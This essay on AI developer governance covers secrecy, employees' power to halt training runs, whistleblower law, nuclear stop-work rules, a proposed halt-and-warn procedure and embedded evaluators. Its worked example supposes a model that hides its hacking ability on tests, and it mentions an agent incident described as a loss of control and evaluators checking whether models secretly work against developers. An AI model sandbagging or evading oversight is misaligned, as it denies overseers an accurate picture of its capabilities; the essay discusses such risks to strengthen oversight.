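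A leaked design can harm safety as well as profits. If competitors learn that a less readable chain of thought makes a model more capable, they have a reason to copy the technique. Pachocki worried about such a race when he responded to the article on Astra, and the dismissed researchers thought the article had undermined their work to prevent one. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access close to that of its own employees, but told its employees not to share model architectures because of the high risk of a leak. Other information is dangerous in itself, such as instructions for making a pathogen or details of an unpatched software flaw.

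Confidentiality also makes it easier for people to speak frankly inside the company. A researcher is more likely to tell two dozen colleagues that a launch could be catastrophic if she doesn't expect to read her message in a newspaper. Managers are more likely to invite sceptics to an early discussion if they trust them to keep it private. If somebody leaks that discussion, the next one may include only five executives, and employees who might have halted the work won't hear about the problem.

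This argument is strong for protecting weights, designs, dangerous details and the privacy of ordinary debate, but much weaker for hiding managers' decisions. A competitor can't build anything from the news that a company resumed a training run before finishing its safety review. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch argue that OpenAI polices its safety staff but not its own behaviour, and point out that it kept quiet about at least one other incident involving its agents for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

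Outsiders often can't tell which purpose secrecy serves. In October, auditors from METR and Redwood Research reported finding many security flaws at OpenAI, and the company blacked out nearly half of their final report, according to IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对*. Publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, which weakens that reason for secrecy, but the blacked-out pages may still describe systems that an attacker could study.

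### A halt right in exchange for silence

A company could also cite employees' right to halt work as a reason to forbid outside disclosure, telling them that they no longer need to talk to a newspaper because they can stop a dangerous run themselves. This argument has some force, because a halt works faster than a warning and keeps secrets inside the company. Even the right-to-warn letter accepted that staff should first use an internal process if an adequate one exists.

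A halt lasts only until somebody reviews it. If managers override it, an employee who has promised silence in exchange for the right to halt work can neither stop the work nor tell anyone outside the company that it has resumed. The company could also narrow that right a year later, even though her duty of confidentiality might last for life. Former employees would get nothing from the bargain, because they can't halt anything. And if nobody may reveal how often managers override halts, outsiders can't judge whether the right is worth having. Asking employees to try a halt before going public would be fairer than asking them never to speak publicly.

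In California, SB-53 limits the bargain, because a developer couldn't use a halt right to stop a covered employee from writing to the attorney general. It could still try to forbid her from going to the press. No frontier developer appears to have offered such a deal, or published a general halt right that it could offer. But OpenAI made a similar move in its reply to the right-to-warn letter, which Axios reported. The letter called for freedom to speak outside the company, and OpenAI responded by pointing to internal channels.

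### When it pays to keep staff quiet

The cost model can show when a manager would rather restrict his staff than honour a halt. As before, the delay costs $50 million, the expected cost of an accident is $20 million, and a disclosure would cost $200 million. Now suppose the company can spend $10 million on restricting access and deterring staff from talking. The table gives the manager's expected costs, in millions of dollars, if he overrides the halt.

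| Situation | Probability of disclosure | Accident | Restrictions | Disclosure | Total | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.25 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 70 | Honours the halt |
| Restrictions work well | 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | Overrides it |
| Legal protection limits their effect | 0.12 | 20 | 10 | 24 | 54 | Honours the halt |

Without restrictions on staff, overriding the halt costs more than the delay, so the manager waits. If spending $10 million to restrict his staff cuts the probability of disclosure to 5%, he saves money by doing so and resuming the run. If whistleblower laws give employees enough confidence that the same spending cuts the probability only to 12%, an override again costs more than waiting.

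Call the cost of the restrictions c, and the probability of disclosure that remains after them q′. Provided that he would honour the halt without restrictions, he still honours it when:

D ≤ hH + c + q′L

In the example, the restrictions are worthwhile only if they bring the probability of disclosure below 10%. The possibility that employees will go public therefore protects a halt only as long as managers can't easily make disclosure unlikely.

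Legal protection may have to produce a probability above 12%, however, because a company can use the same restrictions against more than one halt. If it expects two similar halts, the restrictions cost $5 million per halt, so each override costs $49 million and the manager resumes both runs. If the company has already paid for the restrictions, perhaps to keep out spies, they add nothing to the cost of an override, which is then $44 million. The manager would then wait only if the probability were at least 15%, as in the basic model.

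Restrictions can also do a company more harm than its managers expect. Dismissing staff may create the publicity the company wanted to avoid. OpenAI's October dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, led to a public letter and drew lawmakers' attention, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* notes. Secrecy may also make accidents more likely, because fewer people can spot the early signs. If it raised the probability of an accident from 2% to 3%, the override in the table's second row would cost $50 million, the same as the delay, and the restrictions would no longer save the manager anything.

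The calculation so far assumes that somebody calls a halt. If the restrictions hide the danger from everyone who might object, the company pays $10 million for the restrictions and bears the $20 million expected cost of an accident, but faces no delay or disclosure. Its total cost of $30 million is lower than in any row of the table. Whistleblower protection can't change this, because nobody who would speak out knows there is anything to disclose. Employees would also need a right to see the test results.

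## How could one procedure join the power to halt with the right to warn?

Some American nuclear workers can stop a dangerous job themselves and ask the government to investigate it. An AI developer could copy much of this arrangement, but it would need someone outside the company to do what the government does for nuclear sites.

### Stopping and reporting in nuclear work

A federal safety regulation, 10 CFR part 851, gives two related rights to employees of private contractors at the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*. Workers may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm and that there is too little time to use the normal reporting procedures. They may also stop work when they discover that imminent danger or another serious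 hazard threatens employees, but they must do so "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the site's approved procedures.

Individual sites can go further. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, the Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* gives every employee the authority to stop work immediately, whichever contractor employs them. Contractors must follow the policy under their contracts, and union leaders agreed to it. The *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* at Jefferson Lab, one of the department's laboratories, is also meant to protect equipment and the environment. That broader purpose suits AI better, because the federal rule covers hazards to employees, while AI researchers usually worry about harm to other people.

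The same workers can go outside their company and request an investigation anonymously, according to the Department of Energy's worksite poster *Job safety and health* (2024). Contractors must also let workers report hazards without reprisal and must respond promptly, as described in a Department of Energy pamphlet (2015). A Hanford worker can therefore stop a job and ask for an official investigation on the same day.

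Part 851 covers only contractors' activities at the department's sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates commercial nuclear plants. Its rule 50.7, *Employee protection* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids licence holders and their contractors to punish employees for acts that section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects. These include reporting a suspected violation to the employer, testifying before Congress and refusing to take part in a practice that nuclear law forbids. An employer that retaliates may be fined or lose its licence. But employers can still discipline employees for unrelated, legitimate reasons, so the two sides can argue about motive, as they would under California's SB-53.

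NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* summarises a June 1986 letter to Duke Power about alleged discrimination against an employee. A licence holder had disputed the NRC's view that this protection covered purely internal reports, but the NRC maintained that employees who report nuclear safety problems to their employer are protected even if they never contact the regulator. On that view, an engineer who stops a job and explains why to her manager has also made a protected report.

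The written rules don't show how often workers stop jobs, or how many are punished for it. A contractor can put up a poster listing workers' rights and still employ a foreman who punishes people for using them.

An AI developer could adopt Hanford's policy now, applying it to training runs instead of construction jobs, but it couldn't create an outside regulator like the NRC. The NRC licenses plants, sets technical standards and employs inspectors who can check whether a worker's allegation is right. No American agency does all this for AI. California's attorney general can receive employees' reports and go to court. In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit is a slow way to find out whether a halted training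 run should resume.

The evidence is also harder to judge, which makes it difficult to decide when work should resume. A nuclear worker can often point to a leak or a radiation reading, while an AI researcher may have only a test score that nobody can explain. In its guide to stop-work authority, the United Steelworkers (USW, 2022) recommends that a stop last until workers, the union and management are all satisfied that the hazard has gone. That is reasonable for a leaking valve, which can be repaired and tested. But competent people may disagree about an AI model for months, and one unconvinced person could keep a run stopped indefinitely. An AI developer's procedure therefore needs a deadline and someone with the authority to decide whether work resumes.

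### From a halt to a public warning

The table sets out one possible procedure. Its time limits are illustrative, and no frontier developer is known to have adopted anything like it.

| Step | Illustrative limit | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| An employee halts the run | Takes effect at once | Any restart without a finding triggers a notice to an independent body |
| The employee gives a written reason | 2 hours after the halt | The halt lapses |
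| The board's safety committee receives the reason | 8 hours after the halt | The independent body receives a notice |
| Two reviewers from outside the project give a finding | 48 hours after the halt | The independent body receives a notice |
| Management accepts the finding or overrides it with written reasons | Restart at least 12 hours after an override | An earlier restart counts as a missed step |
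| The independent body judges an override | 72 hours after the override | The employee may warn the public |
| Management corrects and explains a missed step | 24 hours after the body asks | The employee may warn the public |

The halt should do as little damage as possible. If engineers save a copy of the model before they pause the run, a mistaken halt wastes some computer time but not weeks of training. To call a halt, the employee should need only a reasonable belief that the danger is serious, because the review is meant to establish proof. Her written reason should describe what she saw, what she fears and what evidence would change her mind.

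The project's managers shouldn't choose the reviewers, and the reviewers' bonuses shouldn't depend on the project's deadline. The board needs to hear about the halt before anyone decides how it ends, because directors who learn of an override a month later can't prevent it.

The software that records a halt should automatically notify the independent body of any override. Otherwise the employee has to choose between obeying her manager and going behind his back. Automatic notice also means she doesn't have to leak anything, which matters because a company can easily trace a leak to somebody who has already complained internally, as Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, warns.

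A public warning comes last, and it should say only what kind of work the company resumed, what danger the employee had reported and which step failed. The public doesn't need the model's weights, its design or instructions for making a pathogen. The procedure also shouldn't delay reports that the law already protects. A covered employee in California may write to the attorney general on the first day, and a company that told her to wait for the reviewers would be using the procedure to silence her.

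This makes the right-to-warn letter's phrase "after other processes have failed" testable. A court could check whether the reviewers gave a finding within 48 hours, or whether somebody restarted the run before they gave one.

If the company overrides a halt and gives written reasons, the dispute goes to the independent body. The employee may go public only if the body doesn't answer in time, or if it objects and the company carries on. Without a deadline, a slow or underfunded body could keep the employee quiet for as long as the run lasted, though a company could fairly complain that the deadline makes it suffer for the body's slowness.

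Employees and managers could both abuse the procedure. An employee who dislikes a product could call a halt every week on a new pretext, so the company might allow only one halt per problem unless new evidence appears. It might also discipline people who halt work in bad faith, much as part 851 requires nuclear workers to act responsibly. It shouldn't discipline people for being wrong, or few would risk calling a halt. Managers could delay by appointing the reviewers late or giving them too many documents to read, so the 48 hours run from the halt and not from the reviewers' appointment.

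A short limit also makes the halt easier to honour. A two-week limit would give the reviewers more time, but managers would have a much stronger reason to get around it.

### A run stopped on Monday

Suppose a researcher is checking a model partway through training. At 10:00 on Monday she sees that its score on a hacking test has fallen from 60% to 20% in a week, even though it has become better at programming. The test software may be broken, or the model may have learned to hide what it can do. She pauses the run. By noon she has written half a page giving the scores and both explanations. Two reviewers from another department start their review that afternoon, and the board's safety committee receives her note before 18:00.

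The reviewers find nothing wrong with the software. On Tuesday morning they give a copy of the model a little extra training on similar tasks, and its score jumps to 65%. So little training shouldn't have produced such a large gain, so the model could probably do the tasks all along. At 16:00, 30 hours after the halt, the reviewers uphold it until the team has repeated the other safety tests with the same kind of extra training.

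If management agrees, the matter ends there. The company has lost some time but disclosed nothing confidential, and the researcher has no reason to call a newspaper. If the reviewers had found a fault in the software, they would have lifted the halt, and the procedure would have worked equally well.

Suppose the chief executive disagrees with the reviewers and overrides them in writing at 18:00 on Tuesday. He argues that the model has no internet access and that the team can repeat the tests while training continues. The board and the independent body receive his reasons along with the reviewers' finding. The run can't restart before 06:00 on Wednesday, so the board has twelve hours to stop him. If it doesn't, training resumes, and the independent body has until 18:00 on Friday to judge the dispute.

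The body may well agree with him. If it objects and he continues anyway, the researcher is allowed to tell the public that the company is training a model against the advice of its own reviewers and the independent body, and that the model may be hiding its hacking ability. She is not allowed to publish the test.

By Friday evening the run could have continued for 60 hours. That may not matter if the model is isolated, but it would matter a great deal if the model could reach other companies' computers. A stricter rule would keep the run stopped until the independent body answered. However, outsiders could then hold up a company's work by responding slowly, and few developers would voluntarily accept that.

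In the last version, a manager doesn't wait for the reviewers. At 22:00 on Monday he copies the saved model and restarts training under another name. The software should detect this and alert the board and the independent body that night, but he has found a way around it. At 10:00 on Tuesday an engineer notices the job and tells the independent body, which gives the company until 10:00 on Wednesday to stop the run and explain. The company doesn't reply, so either employee may now tell the public that the company secretly restarted a run during a safety review. They may do this even if the researcher was wrong about the model, because the company broke its promise to wait.

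This version depends on the engineer. If only the manager and two loyal colleagues could see the list of running jobs, nobody would start the 24-hour clock. Someone outside the company would also need to be able to inspect the list.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators come closest to filling that role. They are outside safety assessors with access to a developer's systems and records similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, added that many risks depend as much on how a company monitors its models and responds to alarming behaviour as on the models. An evaluator who studies a company's monitoring and responses could also check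 whether managers honour halts.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Anthropic has delivered more. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. A stronger arrangement followed on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR.

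Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. So if managers overrode an employee's decision to halt work, the employee could apparently tell METR in person.

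OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the agreements grant much narrower access. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's and OpenAI's descriptions of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but hasn't kept Altman's promise.

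An OpenAI employee couldn't easily tell Apollo about a concealed override in confidence. OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

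Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. With a time-stamped record of halts, Apollo could establish an override without relying on anyone's word. But OpenAI would first have to keep such a record and include it in Apollo's assignment.

The main objection to embedded evaluators is that the companies choose them and set their terms. Reuters reports that before the October agreement, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes model architecture, yet a dispute could be entirely about architecture, for example if researchers objected to a design that made a model's reasoning harder to read. The published terms also don't give any evaluator the power to stop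 a run or the job of receiving notice of an override.

### An audit team, a government office or a coordinator

A company could give some of the work to an internal audit team. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a team that is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board on how well the company manages risk. Many listed companies already have one. Schuett suggests that an AI developer's team could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. The team would be a natural choice to appoint the reviewers, keep the record of halts and make sure the board sees it.

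Studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though the studies did not cover frontier AI developers. He warns that an audit team slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practice. Capture is the most serious risk here, because the team would have to report on people who influence its members' careers. An audit team could run the internal part of the procedure well, but a different group would have to serve as the independent body.

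A government whistleblower office would be properly independent. Beri and Baker propose a central office for the AI industry that would receive and investigate tips. Employees could report anonymously through a lawyer or a website, and get advice if they weren't sure they had seen a violation. Officials could offer visas to whistleblowers from abroad. The office would pay successful whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does. The SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

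Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty doesn't suit halts. A researcher who stops a run before the company breaks the law receives nothing, because there is no penalty, but she may become rich if she waits until the violation has happened. A few people might delay a warning for that reason, though at least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seemed to have moral motives. An office that handles overrides would do better to promise protection and a quick answer than a reward, and it would need technical staff to provide that answer. Beri and Baker deal mainly with how to attract tips, and they note that earlier programmes started slowly.

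Coordinated disclosure would help with details that are dangerous to publish. In cybersecurity, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker in private and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. Supporters of a similar system for AI want a government coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies that could prepare defences. If a model could break into a common type of server, the people who run those servers would be told before the press.

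But such a coordinator would deal with what a model can do, not with whether a company should have resumed a run. Vague definitions of a dangerous capability could also swamp it with trivial reports. And a company could use the waiting period as an excuse for silence by repeatedly insisting that defenders weren't ready. The employee should therefore be able to disclose the override on time, even while the technical details remain secret.

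### Acting together

Employees can also try to protect a halt by acting together. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced it two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, and encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

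Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that this leverage is unusually large. The best researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable, so if a dozen threatened to leave, a company would want to negotiate whatever the law required, even if they hadn't formed an official union. The law doesn't protect a strike purely about public safety, but Alexander thinks a company would hesitate to fire dozens of researchers at once in front of the national press.

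Alexander also suggests deals between staff at different companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build one if they don't. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike to prevent that. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one. Alexander admits that this example may be close to illegal, and that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build such a model.

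A staff organisation could support the joint procedure by nominating one of the two reviewers, publishing the number of overrides each year and paying for a lawyer when a company punishes somebody for halting work. It would also give employees a way to demand that a company adopt the procedure.

The main objection is that staff have interests of their own. Alexander recommends starting with the fear that AI will automate researchers' jobs, because that issue would attract colleagues who care less about safety. This may be good tactics, but it would let managers say that the next halt was really about jobs. Employees who own shares might also vote against a halt that threatened the company's value. Groups also take time to agree, and a strike vote next week would not stop a model that is breaking into another company's computers now. Individual employees would still need the power to stop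 the run first and argue about it afterwards.
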